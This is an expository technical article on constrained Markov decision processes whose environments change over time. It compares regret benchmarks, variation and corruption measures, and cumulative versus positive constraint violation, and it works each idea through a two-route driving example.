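# Regret and Violation Guarantees for Constrained Markov Decision Processes That Change over Time

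## Constrained Markov decision processes and learning over episodes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models sequential decisions in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping an expected cost within a budget. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent only maximizes reward. Eitan Altman's 1999 book remains the usual reference for the theory. *Regret Minimization in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Stradi, 2025) gives some typical uses: an autonomous car must reach its destination without crashing, a bidding program in an advertising auction has a limited amount to spend, and a recommender system should avoid showing users offensive items.

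The agent usually starts without knowing the environment and learns by acting which choices bring reward and which incur cost. Until it has learnt enough, it loses some reward and sometimes exceeds its cost budget. Theoretical work puts upper bounds on both the lost reward and the budget violations, but most of it assumes that the environment stays the same, which is not true for a car driving in changing weather. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, present their algorithm as the first with such bounds when rewards, costs and dynamics all change during learning. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, or ones whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features, but they do not cover deep neural networks.

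### States, policies and the budget

Interaction runs over K episodes of H steps each. At step h the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r_h(s, a), incurs a cost g_h(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither can total more than H in an episode. A policy π assigns to every step and state a probability for each action. Its value V_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode that starts from the initial state, and V_g(π) is the expected total cost. With a budget b, the problem is to

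maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≤ b.

A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how the theory works. Some papers, including Ding and Lavaei's, instead require a "utility" to reach a threshold. Replacing each step's utility u with the cost 1 − u converts this requirement into an upper limit on cost.

A simple example has one state and one step. In each episode, a driver picks one of two routes. The slow route has reward 0.2 and cost 0, and the fast route has reward 1 and cost c. The budget on expected cost is 0.3. If the driver picks the fast route with probability p, the value is 0.2 + 0.8p and the expected cost is cp.

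At c = 0.2 the driver can always go fast, because the cost is within the budget, and the value is 1. At c = 0.9 the budget limits p to at most 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and the best value drops to 0.467. When the driver does go fast, the cost is 0.9, three times the budget. The policy still satisfies the constraint, because the constraint applies only to the average cost over the policy's randomness (and, in longer problems, the environment's).

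### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Policies are an awkward thing to optimise over directly. The chance of reaching a late state is a product of action probabilities at earlier steps, so the value is not a concave function of the policy. The standard remedy is to optimise over the occupancy measure q_h(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. In these variables value and cost are plain weighted sums:

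V_r = Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a) and V_g = Σ q_h(s, a) g_h(s, a), summing over all h, s and a.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write out the resulting linear program for the episodic case. It maximises the first sum while the second stays at or below b. The remaining constraints make sure that q describes a real policy: no entry is negative, the entries at step 1 match the initial state, and the probability of being in a state at any later step equals the probability that flows into it from the step before,

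Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′).

Any solution determines a policy, where π_h(a | s) is q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, ·) over all actions. For the two routes, the program has two variables that sum to 1 and one other constraint, c · q(fast) ≤ 0.3. When the environment changes between episodes, each episode has its own program, and *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses each program's solution as the benchmark for that episode.

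The best policy may have to randomise because of the geometry of the program. Without a budget, the corners of the feasible region are deterministic policies, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner. The budget cuts the region and creates new corners on the edges between old ones, where two deterministic policies mix. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a general result by Feinberg and Rothblum. In a decision process that is sure to end, with m constraints, some optimal solution picks at random, at the start, one of m + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next at a single state. With one budget there are two policies, which at c = 0.9 are "always slow", chosen with probability two thirds, and "always fast", chosen with probability one third.

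Ding and Lavaei, following Altman, say that requiring a deterministic policy can lose as much value as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. The loss in the example is close to that if c is 0.301. "Always fast" then slightly exceeds the budget, so the best deterministic policy is "always slow", with value 0.2, while going fast 99.7% of the time is within budget and has value 0.997.

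The budget also rules out backward induction, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process. Backward induction starts at the last step and picks the best action in each state, which works when that choice does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Under a budget it does, because cost incurred in one state leaves less of the budget for the others. Efroni and colleagues point this out and therefore use linear programming.

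### The price of cost

The alternative is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier μ ≥ 0, also called the dual variable:

L(π, μ) = V_r(π) − μ (V_g(π) − b).

For a fixed μ this is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − μg, so backward induction works again. Let D(μ) be the largest value of L over all policies, and V* the best value within budget. D(μ) is never below V*, because the optimal constrained policy keeps V_g at or below b, which makes the subtracted term zero or negative. The smallest D(μ) equals V*, a property known as strong duality. For finite CMDPs this is linear-programming duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it more generally for bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget.

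In the two-route example at c = 0.9, going fast contributes 1 − 0.9μ to the Lagrangian and going slow contributes 0.2, so D(μ) = 0.3μ + max(0.2, 1 − 0.9μ). This function decreases until μ = 0.889 and then increases. Its minimum value, 0.467, is the constrained optimum. At c = 0.2 the minimum is at μ = 0, because always going fast stays under budget without any penalty on cost.

However, the multiplier μ alone does not determine the policy. At μ = 0.889, the fast route's reward minus μ times its cost is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, equal to the slow route's. Every mixture of the two routes maximises the Lagrangian, including "always fast", and only the budget selects the mixture of one third. An algorithm that follows μ from episode to episode may therefore exceed the budget in some episodes and stay below it in others.

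Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, prove that the optimal multiplier μ* is also the rate at which the best value falls as the budget tightens. At c = 0.9, cutting the budget from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the best value by 0.089, which is 0.889 times 0.1. Strong duality also implies that V_r(π) ≤ V* + μ*(V_g(π) − b) for any policy, safe or not, so an agent that overspends by x can gain at most μ*·x in reward. The "always fast" policy overspends by 0.6 and gains 0.533, which is exactly this limit.

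How large can μ* get? The answer depends on the strict-feasibility margin γ, the largest amount by which any policy stays under the budget. Slater's condition is the requirement that γ be positive. Ding and colleagues give a short proof of the bound, which in cost form runs as follows. Let π̄ be a policy whose expected cost is at most b − γ. Since D(μ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄:

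V* = D(μ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) − μ*(V_g(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + μ*γ.

Rearranging gives μ* ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄))/γ, and because no value exceeds H, μ* ≤ H/γ. In the example, "always slow" has zero cost, so γ = 0.3 regardless of the fast route's cost, and H/γ = 3.33. At c = 0.9, the first bound is (0.467 − 0.2)/0.3 = 0.889, which equals μ*.

A thin margin can make the multiplier very high. Suppose instead that the slow route had a cost of 0.25 and the fast one 0.31. The margin would be 0.05 and the multiplier 13.3, because a tiny increase in the budget would allow much more fast driving.

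Algorithms use the bound to decide how large the multiplier may get. Ding and colleagues adjust the multiplier after every episode and keep it between 0 and 2H/γ. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, switch it between 0 and (H + 1)/γ, depending on whether the last policy appears to exceed the budget. Both methods require knowing γ, or a lower bound on it, in advance. For changing environments, Ding and Lavaei assume that one γ holds in every episode, which keeps the multiplier below H/γ throughout. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the argument behind the bound to problems without episodes, where the bound becomes 1/γ because the objective is the average reward per step.

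### Learning when nothing changes

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. A learning agent knows only what it has observed on the paths it took. Regret is the total reward it loses over the K episodes compared with the best policy that stays within the budget. Violation is the total amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget over the same episodes.

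Efroni and colleagues control both regret and constraint violation through optimism. For each state and action, the agent averages the observed rewards and costs and puts a confidence interval around each average, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. It then plans using the highest rewards and lowest costs in these intervals, and it can choose any transition probabilities that the data do not rule out. The agent gets its next policy by solving the linear program for this optimistic environment.

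Optimism about cost keeps the agent from discarding the optimal policy. With high probability, the estimated costs are no higher than the true ones, so the optimal policy's estimated cost is within the budget. The chosen policy therefore has an estimated value of at least V*. Its true value can fall short of V*, and its true cost can exceed the budget, by no more than the estimation errors. Those errors are of the order of the interval widths, which shrink as 1/√n with the number of visits n, and the sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to N is about 2√N. Over K episodes, regret and violation therefore both grow as √K, multiplied by factors for the horizon and the size of the environment.

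In the two-route example, this makes the agent exceed its budget at first. Stradi and colleagues use an interval of √(4 ln(KSA/δ)/n) on either side of the average, for S states and A actions. Suppose there are K = 10,000 episodes, the failure probability δ is 0.05, and the fast route's true cost and observed average are both 0.9. After 100 fast trips the half-width is still 0.72, so the optimistic cost is 0.18 and the agent takes the fast route every time, exceeding the budget by 0.6 per episode. It begins to mix in the slow route only after about 143 fast trips. After 1,000, the half-width is 0.23, the agent takes the fast route 45% of the time, and it exceeds the budget by 0.10 per episode.

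If a total grows as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so four times as many episodes double the total and halve the average. Several kinds of algorithm reach this rate when the environment is fixed. Stradi and colleagues reach it by updating the policy state by state, without solving a linear program in each episode. Ding and colleagues reach it for linearly parameterised environments. Their bounds scale as dH³√K, where d is the number of features, and don't depend on the number of states. Stradi's thesis lists algorithms with even smaller violation, which stays constant as K grows if a strictly safe policy exists and is zero if the agent knows such a policy beforehand. Their regret is still of order √K.

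The confidence intervals are valid only if old and new samples come from the same environment. Suppose the fast route costs 0.2 for many episodes, then 0.9 once roadworks begin. The best value falls from 1 to 0.467 and the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.889, while γ stays at 0.3 because the slow route still costs nothing. An agent that keeps its old policy exceeds the budget by 0.6 in every episode. Its confidence interval for the fast route's cost is still narrow and close to 0.2, so the linear program keeps returning "always fast" until enough new trips raise the average, which takes more trips when the record from before the change is longer.

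## Measures of how much the environment changes

The damage that changes like the roadworks do over a whole run depends on their number, size and duration. Bounds for changing environments therefore include a measure of the change. Researchers use several such measures, and for the same run of episodes one can be thousands of times larger than another.

### Switches and variation budgets

The simplest measure is the number of switches J. It counts the episodes in which any reward, cost or transition probability differs from its value in the episode before:

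J = number of episodes k ≥ 2 with (r_k, g_k, P_k) ≠ (r_{k−1}, g_{k−1}, P_{k−1}).

Counting switches works well for an environment that stays constant for long stretches and then jumps, but the count doesn't reflect the size of each change. A cost that rises by 0.0001 per episode for 10,000 episodes has 9,999 switches, the same number as a cost that alternates between 0 and 1 every episode.

Variation budgets add up the sizes instead. For finite environments, Wei and colleagues take the largest change in any state and action at each step, and sum over steps and episodes:

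B_r = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} Σ_{h=1}^{H} max_{s,a} |r_{k+1,h}(s, a) − r_{k,h}(s, a)|

B_g = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} Σ_{h=1}^{H} max_{s,a} |g_{k+1,h}(s, a) − g_{k,h}(s, a)|

B_P = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} Σ_{h=1}^{H} max_{s,a} ‖P_{k+1,h}(· | s, a) − P_{k,h}(· | s, a)‖₁

The total is B = B_r + B_g + B_P. The norm in the last line is the sum of absolute differences over all next states, so if a probability of 0.1 moves from one next state to another, the norm is 0.2. "Budget" here means a cap on total change over the run, not the cost budget b.

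Because of the maximum, raising every cost by 0.1 adds no more than raising a single cost by 0.1. Ding and Lavaei point out that rewards and costs may differ freely from one step to the next within an episode, since only changes between episodes matter. They also let the cost budget b vary between episodes, but leave it out of the sums and assume that the agent knows its value. For linearly parameterised environments, they replace the largest change with the Euclidean distance between the parameter vectors of consecutive episodes.

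A small number of switches implies small variation budgets. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and the norm of a difference between two probability distributions is at most 2, so J switches give B_r and B_g of at most JH and B_P of at most 2JH. A small budget does not imply few switches, since the creeping cost has 9,999 switches and a B_g of only 1. In *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Touati and Vincent (2020) say the main advantage of a variation budget is that it covers both slow and abrupt change. Variation budgets remain common for problems without constraints, for instance in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

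### Changes in the best policy, and distance from a baseline

Ding and Lavaei also need a measure of how much the best policy changes. If π*_k is the best policy within budget in episode k, the measure is

B_* = Σ_{k=2}^{K} Σ_{h=1}^{H} max_s ‖π*_{k,h}(· | s) − π*_{k−1,h}(· | s)‖₁.

In the two-route example, the best policy takes the fast route with probability 1 when c = 0.2 and with probability 1/3 when c = 0.9. Each change of c between these values moves 2/3 of the probability from one route to the other, which adds 4/3 to B_*.

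Corruption works differently. It compares each episode with one fixed baseline instead of with the episode before. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, define

C_g = min_g Σ_{k=1}^{K} ‖E[g_k] − g‖₁, C_r = min_r Σ_{k=1}^{K} ‖E[r_k] − r‖₁, C = max(C_r, C_g).

The minimum runs over all fixed tables of costs (or rewards) between 0 and 1, and the norm sums over every step, state and action. Because the measure uses expected values, random noise around a constant average adds nothing. The best baseline for each entry is the median of its expected values over the run, since the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. The measure leaves out transition probabilities, which in this setting are unknown to the agent but never change, so a bound in terms of C covers changing rewards and costs but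 not changing dynamics.

If C is the larger of C_r and C_g, it can be large even when only the rewards change. Suppose the fast route's reward alternates between 0 and 1 while all costs stay constant. Then C_r is K/2, and a bound that grows with C becomes vacuous, even though algorithms exist whose regret against a fixed policy stays of order √K when rewards change arbitrarily and costs do not. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes C from the constraints alone, for multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states.

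### One lasting switch, a drift and a hundred spikes

The measures give different results on the two-route example with K = 10,000. In each case below, the cost c of the fast route moves between 0.2 and 0.9, and everything else stays fixed.

| How the cost c changes | J | B_g | B_* | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting switch from 0.2 to 0.9 at the midpoint | 1 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 3,500 |
| Even drift from 0.2 to 0.9 over the whole run | 9,999 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 1,750 |
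| 100 separate spikes to 0.9, each lasting one episode | 200 | 140 | 267 | 70 |

For the lasting switch, B_g is the size of the jump, 0.7. The corruption C is 3,500 for any baseline between 0.2 and 0.9. With a baseline of 0.2, for example, the first 5,000 episodes add nothing and the last 5,000 add 0.7 each. The drift covers the same distance in 9,999 small steps, so B_g is again 0.7. The drift's median cost is 0.55, and its costs differ from that by 0.175 on average, so C is 1,750. For the spikes, the baseline is 0.2 and only 100 episodes differ from it, each by 0.7, so C is 70. B_g is 140 because the cost both rises and falls by 0.7 at each spike.

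When a single cost changes, C is between B_g/2 and K·B_g/2. The spikes reach the lower limit, and the midpoint switch reaches the upper limit. The lower limit holds because the change between consecutive episodes is at most the sum of their distances from the baseline, and each episode is part of at most two such changes. The upper limit holds because the smallest and largest costs differ by at most B_g, so every episode is within B_g/2 of a baseline halfway between them.

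Corruption also depends on when a switch happens. If c rose to 0.9 after the first 100 episodes and stayed there, the best baseline would be 0.9 and C would be only 70, while B_g would still be 0.7.

The measures C and B enter regret bounds differently. Some algorithms have regret of order √K + C against a fixed policy. For problems without constraints, *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than B^{1/3}K^{2/3} against the best policy of each episode. Leaving out constants and the size of the environment, √K + C is 3,600 for the lasting switch, 1,850 for the drift and 170 for the spikes, while B^{1/3}K^{2/3} is 412, 412 and 2,410. The two kinds of regret use different benchmarks, so only the large gaps are meaningful: √K + C is much larger than B^{1/3}K^{2/3}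 for the switch and the drift, and much smaller for the spikes.

Corruption therefore suits brief disturbances, and variation budgets suit lasting changes of task. After a one-episode spike, the agent's old data are still right, so it does best to carry on as before. If it treated each spike as a new environment, it would discard good data 200 times. After a lasting switch, the old data are wrong, and the agent needs to learn the new cost once. A variation budget counts the switch once, however long the new cost lasts, whereas corruption counts it again in every episode spent away from the baseline. Doubling the length of the run therefore doubles C to 7,000 but leaves B_g at 0.7.

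### Small changes in reward, large changes in the best policy

In the table, B_* rises and falls with B_g, but it need not do so in general. Ding and Lavaei remark that B_* and the variation budgets do not imply anything about each other, and two small examples show why.

Suppose both routes have zero cost and their rewards are 1 and 0.999, swapped after every episode. Each swap changes each route's reward by 0.001, so over 10,000 episodes B_r is about 10. But the best policy switches routes every time, so B_* is about 20,000, the largest value possible in a one-step problem. Shrinking the gap between the rewards would bring B_r arbitrarily close to zero without changing B_*. For the opposite case, suppose the fast route's cost in the original example alternates between 0.05 and 0.25. Then B_g is about 2,000, but the fast route always stays under the budget of 0.3, so the best policy never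 changes and B_* is zero.

Small changes can also shift the best policy through the budget. In the variant with a thin margin, the slow route costs 0.25 and the fast route 0.31, and the best policy takes the fast route 83% of the time. If the fast route's cost rises by 0.04, to 0.35, that share falls to 50%, and B_* grows by 0.67.

Whether B_* matters depends on the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues' policy-optimisation method starts from the previous episode's policy and shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated value. It therefore has to track the best policy as that policy changes, and its regret bound contains B_*. Their value-iteration method computes a new policy from its current estimates in every episode, and its bound contains only the variation budgets. In the swapping example, the part of the policy-optimisation bound that depends on B_* is larger than the total reward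 any agent could lose in 10,000 episodes.

That bound is far too pessimistic, because an agent that always takes the same route loses 0.001 in every other episode, or 5 in total. Zhong and colleagues define their version of B_* for any sequence of benchmark policies, and it is zero for the benchmark "always take the first route". Ding and Lavaei define theirs using the best policy of each episode, so choosing another benchmark can't reduce it. They still prefer policy optimisation, because the best policy under a budget usually randomises and value-based methods usually produce deterministic policies. As a result, their bounds contain B_*. *Bandits in Flux* (2026), on constrained bandits, also keeps both kinds of measure and describes them as complementary.

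### How far the cost of an unchanged policy can move

Variation budgets also limit how unsafe an old policy can become. Suppose the agent uses the same policy π in episodes j and k, with j < k. Write B_g(j, k) and B_P(j, k) for the local variation budgets, which are the sums above restricted to the changes between these two episodes. Then the policy's expected cost satisfies

|V_{g,k}(π) − V_{g,j}(π)| ≤ B_g(j, k) + H · B_P(j, k).

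Wei and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step. Let G_{k,h}(s, a) be the expected cost from step h to the end of episode k, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. It is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost of the rest:

G_{k,h}(s, a) = g_{k,h}(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_{k,h}(s′ | s, a) G_{k,h+1}(s′),

where G_{k,h+1}(s′) is the average over the actions that π takes in s′. At the last step there is no rest, and the difference between episodes j and k is at most the total change in that step's costs. At any earlier step, three things can differ:

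- the cost of the step itself, which moves by at most the change in costs at step h;
- the probabilities of the next states, which add at most H times the change in transition probabilities, because the remaining cost is never more than H;
- the remaining cost from each next state, for which the limit is already known from the step after.

Adding these up from the last step to the first gives the bound. The policy must be the same in both episodes. Wei and colleagues state the lemma with two policies, π and π′, but the argument fails if they differ, since two policies can have different costs even when the environment doesn't change.

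A change in dynamics has a larger effect than a change in costs because it affects the rest of the episode. Suppose a trip has ten steps, and the first leads either to an open road without cost or to a traffic jam that costs 1 at each of the nine remaining steps. If the cost of the first step rises by 0.01, the expected cost of the trip rises by 0.01. If the probability of the jam rises by 0.01, the expected cost rises by 0.09, and in a trip of 100 steps it would rise by 0.99. The bound is somewhat loose here, giving 0.2 for the ten-step trip, mainly because the norm counts the moved probability twice, as a decrease for the open road and as an increase for the jam.

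The bound can be used to calculate how long an old policy stays safe. At c = 0.2, "always fast" is 0.1 under the budget. In the drift, c rises by 0.00007 per episode, so the policy stays within budget for about 1,430 episodes. After the sudden switch, it is over budget immediately. The bound is loose for the spikes because it adds up all movement, even when the cost returns to where it was. After ten spikes the bound equals 14, although c is back at 0.2 and could never exceed 1.

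Data go out of date at the same rate. Over 500 episodes of the drift, the fast route's cost moves by 0.035, which affects how much data to keep. Ding and Lavaei use the same expression, B_g + H · B_P over a stretch of episodes, to allow for outdated data in finite environments.

### One budget for the whole run

So far the agent has had a fresh cost budget in every episode. In a bandit problem with knapsacks, it has a single stock of some resource for the whole run. Each action uses part of the stock, and the run ends when the stock runs out. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, Jiang and Li, 2022) shows that the number of switches and the variation budget are then unsuitable measures of change, because regret can grow in proportion to K even when both are small.

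An example from the literature has K rounds and a stock of K/2 units. In each round the agent either waits, which earns and uses nothing, or acts, which uses one unit. Acting earns 1 in the first half of the run and either 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ in the second half, and the agent cannot tell in advance which it will be. If the agent uses at least K/4 units in the first half and the reward then rises, each of those units would have earned Δ more later, so the agent loses at least KΔ/4. If it uses fewer than K/4 units in the first half and the reward then falls, more than K/4 units are left, and each would have earned at least Δ more earlier, so the agent again loses at least KΔ/4. With K = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, the loss is at least 1,250, although the environment changes only once and the variation budget is 0.5.

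Even an agent that knows every past reward exactly must decide how much of the shared stock to save before the second half begins, so better learning would not help. All rounds draw on this stock, so the loss depends on how much the two halves differ and how long they last.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a global variation budget, which measures how far each round is from the average of the whole run:

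W_1 = Σ_k ‖μ_k − μ̄‖_∞ and W_2 = Σ_k ‖C_k − C̄‖₁.

Here μ_k contains the expected reward of each action in round k, C_k contains each action's expected use of each resource, and μ̄ and C̄ are the averages over all rounds. (This C_k is not the corruption.) The first norm is the largest difference between an action's expected reward and its average. The second adds up the differences in resource use over all resources for each action and takes the largest total. In the example, each round's reward differs from the average by Δ/2, so W_1 = KΔ/2 = 2,500, twice the loss of 1,250. W_2 is zero because acting always uses one unit.

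This measure is close to corruption, but it uses the average instead of the best baseline. For the fast route's cost, it also gives 3,500 for the lasting switch and 1,750 for the drift. For the spikes it gives 139, about twice the corruption, because the spikes raise the average slightly above 0.2 and every ordinary episode then differs from it a little.

The global budget limits what the agent can gain by saving. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible use of the stock earns at most 2(W_1 + q̄W_2) more reward than a plan that allows the same amount in every round. The factor q̄ is the largest value of the resource's dual variable, which corresponds to the multiplier μ in a CMDP, and is at most 1/b, where b is the stock per round. In the example, the even plan loses 1,250 and the bound is 5,000. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that solves a linear program for one round at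 a time and estimates rewards and resource use from recent data. Its regret bound contains the usual terms of order V^{1/3}K^{2/3}, where V is the ordinary variation budget, plus W_1 + q̄W_2 for mistakes in allocating the stock.

In a CMDP with a separate budget for each episode, the agent has no reason to save budget for later episodes, because cost incurred in one episode does not reduce the next episode's budget. The best policy for an episode therefore depends only on that episode's rewards, costs and dynamics.

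## What counts as regret and as violation

Regret in a changing environment can be measured against several sensible benchmarks, and the amount of violation depends on whether safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. These choices affect which guarantees are possible. Against one common benchmark, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation small, even if the environment changes only once.

Below, V_{r,k}(π) and V_{g,k}(π) are the values V_r(π) and V_g(π) in episode k, and π_k is the policy the agent uses in that episode. A policy π is feasible in episode k if V_{g,k}(π) ≤ b.

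### Three benchmarks

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best feasible policy of each episode, π*_k:

dynamic regret = Σ_k [V_{r,k}(π*_k) − V_{r,k}(π_k)].

Ding and Lavaei use this definition, as do Wei and colleagues. Static regret compares the agent with a single policy π° that stays the same for the whole run:

static regret = Σ_k [V_{r,k}(π°) − V_{r,k}(π_k)].

Here π° is the policy with the highest total reward among those that satisfy the budget constraint. The strict version of this constraint requires π° to be feasible in every episode. The looser version only requires its total cost to stay within the total budget, Σ_k V_{g,k}(π°) ≤ Kb, so π° may exceed b in some episodes if it stays far enough below b in others. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2016) defines both versions and proves its bounds for the strict one. Stradi and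 colleagues use the looser one in their work on corrupted CMDPs.

If the environment never changes, the three benchmarks are the same policy. To see how they differ, suppose that the fast route costs 0.2 for half the run and 0.9 for the other half:

- A fixed policy that is feasible in every episode can go fast at most one third of the time, because of the expensive half. It earns 0.467 per episode.
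- A fixed policy that is feasible on average faces an average cost of 0.55 for the fast route. It can go fast 0.3/0.55 = 54.5% of the time and earns 0.636.
- The best policy of each episode always goes fast in the cheap half, where it earns 1, and goes fast one third of the time in the expensive half, where it earns 0.467. Its average is 0.733.

Here the best policy of each episode earns more than the best fixed policy because it can adapt, but that is not always the case. Suppose that in one half of the run both routes give reward 0.2 at cost 0, and in the other half the slow route is unchanged while the fast route gives reward 1 at cost 0.6. Always taking the fast route has an average cost of 0.3, so this fixed policy is feasible on average, and it earns 0.6 per episode. The best policy of each episode must meet the budget in every episode, so when the fast route costs 0.6 it can take that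 route only half the time and earns 0.6. It earns 0.2 in the other half of the run, so its average is 0.4.

| Benchmark | Fast route costs 0.2, then 0.9 | Fast route pays extra in one half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, feasible in every episode | 0.467 | 0.4 |
| Fixed policy, feasible on average | 0.636 | 0.6 |
| Best policy of each episode | 0.733 | 0.4 |

The fixed policy that is feasible in every episode can never beat the other two, since it satisfies the requirements of both. Either of the other two can earn more than the other, so Stradi and colleagues call their regret and Ding and Lavaei's "not comparable". They add that a policy feasible on average can do arbitrarily better than one that must be feasible in every episode. In a variant of the second case, suppose the fast route has reward 1 and cost 1 in a fraction b of the episodes, and both routes have reward 0 and cost 0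 in the rest. "Always fast" then has an average cost of b and earns b per episode. A policy that is feasible in every episode can take the fast route with probability at most b in the episodes where that route has a cost, so it earns at most b² per episode. With a budget of b = 0.01, the first policy earns at least 100 times as much as the second.

The advantage comes from moving budget between episodes over the whole run. A policy that is feasible on average underspends when spending brings nothing and overspends when it brings a lot. A benchmark that changes its policy from episode to episode could also do this. In the first case, it would always go fast in the low-cost half, go fast 44% of the time in the high-cost half, and earn 0.778. Liu and colleagues compare their agent with a benchmark of this kind in the bandit problem with knapsacks.

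Regret can also be negative, because the benchmark must stay within the budget but the agent can exceed it. At c = 0.9, an agent that always takes the fast route has a dynamic regret of about −5,333 after 10,000 episodes, but it exceeds the budget in every episode. An agent that always takes the slow route has no violation and a regret of 0.267 per episode. A regret bound therefore means little without a violation bound, and theorems in this field state both.

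### Two ways to count violation

Write [x]⁺ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two counts of violation differ only in where this operation comes:

cumulative violation = [Σ_k (V_{g,k}(π_k) − b)]⁺

positive violation = Σ_k [V_{g,k}(π_k) − b]⁺.

Cumulative violation adds up the differences between each episode's cost and the budget (cost minus budget), so an episode under the budget offsets one over it. Positive violation drops the negative differences before adding, which prevents this offsetting. Cumulative violation is never larger than positive violation, so a bound on positive violation is also a bound on cumulative violation.

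Suppose that the fast route always costs 0.9. One driver goes fast in every third episode and takes the slow route otherwise. Each fast trip exceeds the budget of 0.3 by 0.6, and the two slow trips that follow are each 0.3 below it, so the cumulative violation is zero. The positive violation is 0.6 in every third episode, or 0.2K over K episodes, which is 2,000 when K is 10,000. A second driver makes the same expected number of fast trips by going fast with probability one third in every episode. The expected cost is then 0.3 in every episode, so the cumulative and positive violations are both zero.

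Cumulative violation also does not depend on the order of the trips. A third driver could go fast on the first 3,333 trips and take the slow route on the rest. The accumulated excess would reach 2,000 after the fast trips, but the slow trips would cancel it by the end of the run, so a bound on cumulative violation that holds only at episode K would allow this.

Whether such cancellation is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. Ding and Lavaei defend it for supply chains and energy systems, where a policy is safe as long as supply and demand balance in the long run. Average power consumption in a wireless transmitter is similar. Ding and Lavaei also argue that the agent may be unable to satisfy the constraint in every episode, because it doesn't know the constraint beforehand and the constraint keeps changing. Stradi and colleagues object that in autonomous driving, avoiding a collision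 today does not undo yesterday's crash. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, point out that an agent that breaks the budget badly in its early episodes, when it knows least, can later reduce its cumulative violation by playing very safe policies, but not its positive violation. Algorithms with bounds on positive violation exist, but they need stronger assumptions or have weaker rates when the environment changes.

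Positive violation is hard to combine with a benchmark that is feasible only on average. In the first case above, the fixed policy that goes fast 54.5% of the time is 0.191 under the budget in the low-cost half and 0.191 over it in the high-cost half. These cancel, so its cumulative violation is zero, but its positive violation over 10,000 episodes is about 955. An agent that has to keep both static regret and positive violation low must therefore match the reward of a policy whose own positive violation is high. Stradi and colleagues name this as a central difficulty in their work on bandits, because the agent can't simply discard actions that break the budget in some rounds if the benchmark may use them.

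### What an expected-cost constraint leaves unprotected

The driver who randomises has zero violation under both definitions, although a third of the trips exceed the budget, because both use the expected cost. If violation were computed from the cost of the route actually taken, this driver's expected positive violation would be 0.2K, the same as for the driver who goes fast in every third episode. Stradi and colleagues point out for bandits that even the optimal policy would then have violation that grows in proportion to K, so no learning algorithm could do well. They therefore measure violation on the agent's randomised strategy.

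A bound on positive violation gives a weaker guarantee for actual costs. Actual costs scatter around their expected values, and the differences partly cancel, so the total actual cost exceeds the total budget by at most the positive violation plus a term of order √K. For the randomising driver, the number of fast trips in 10,000 episodes is about 3,333 with a standard deviation of 47, so the total cost differs from the total budget of 3,000 by about 42 in a typical run. The guarantee applies only to the total and doesn't determine which trips are costly.

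The constraint also does not cap the cost of a single episode. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of at most b implies that the probability of a cost of x or more is at most b/x. With a budget of 0.3 for a ten-step trip, a policy could incur a cost of 9 on one trip in thirty and no cost on the others. The constraint does not distinguish this policy from one that incurs a cost of exactly 0.3 on every trip. A policy can also take all its risks in one rare situation, such as fog, and still be within the budget.

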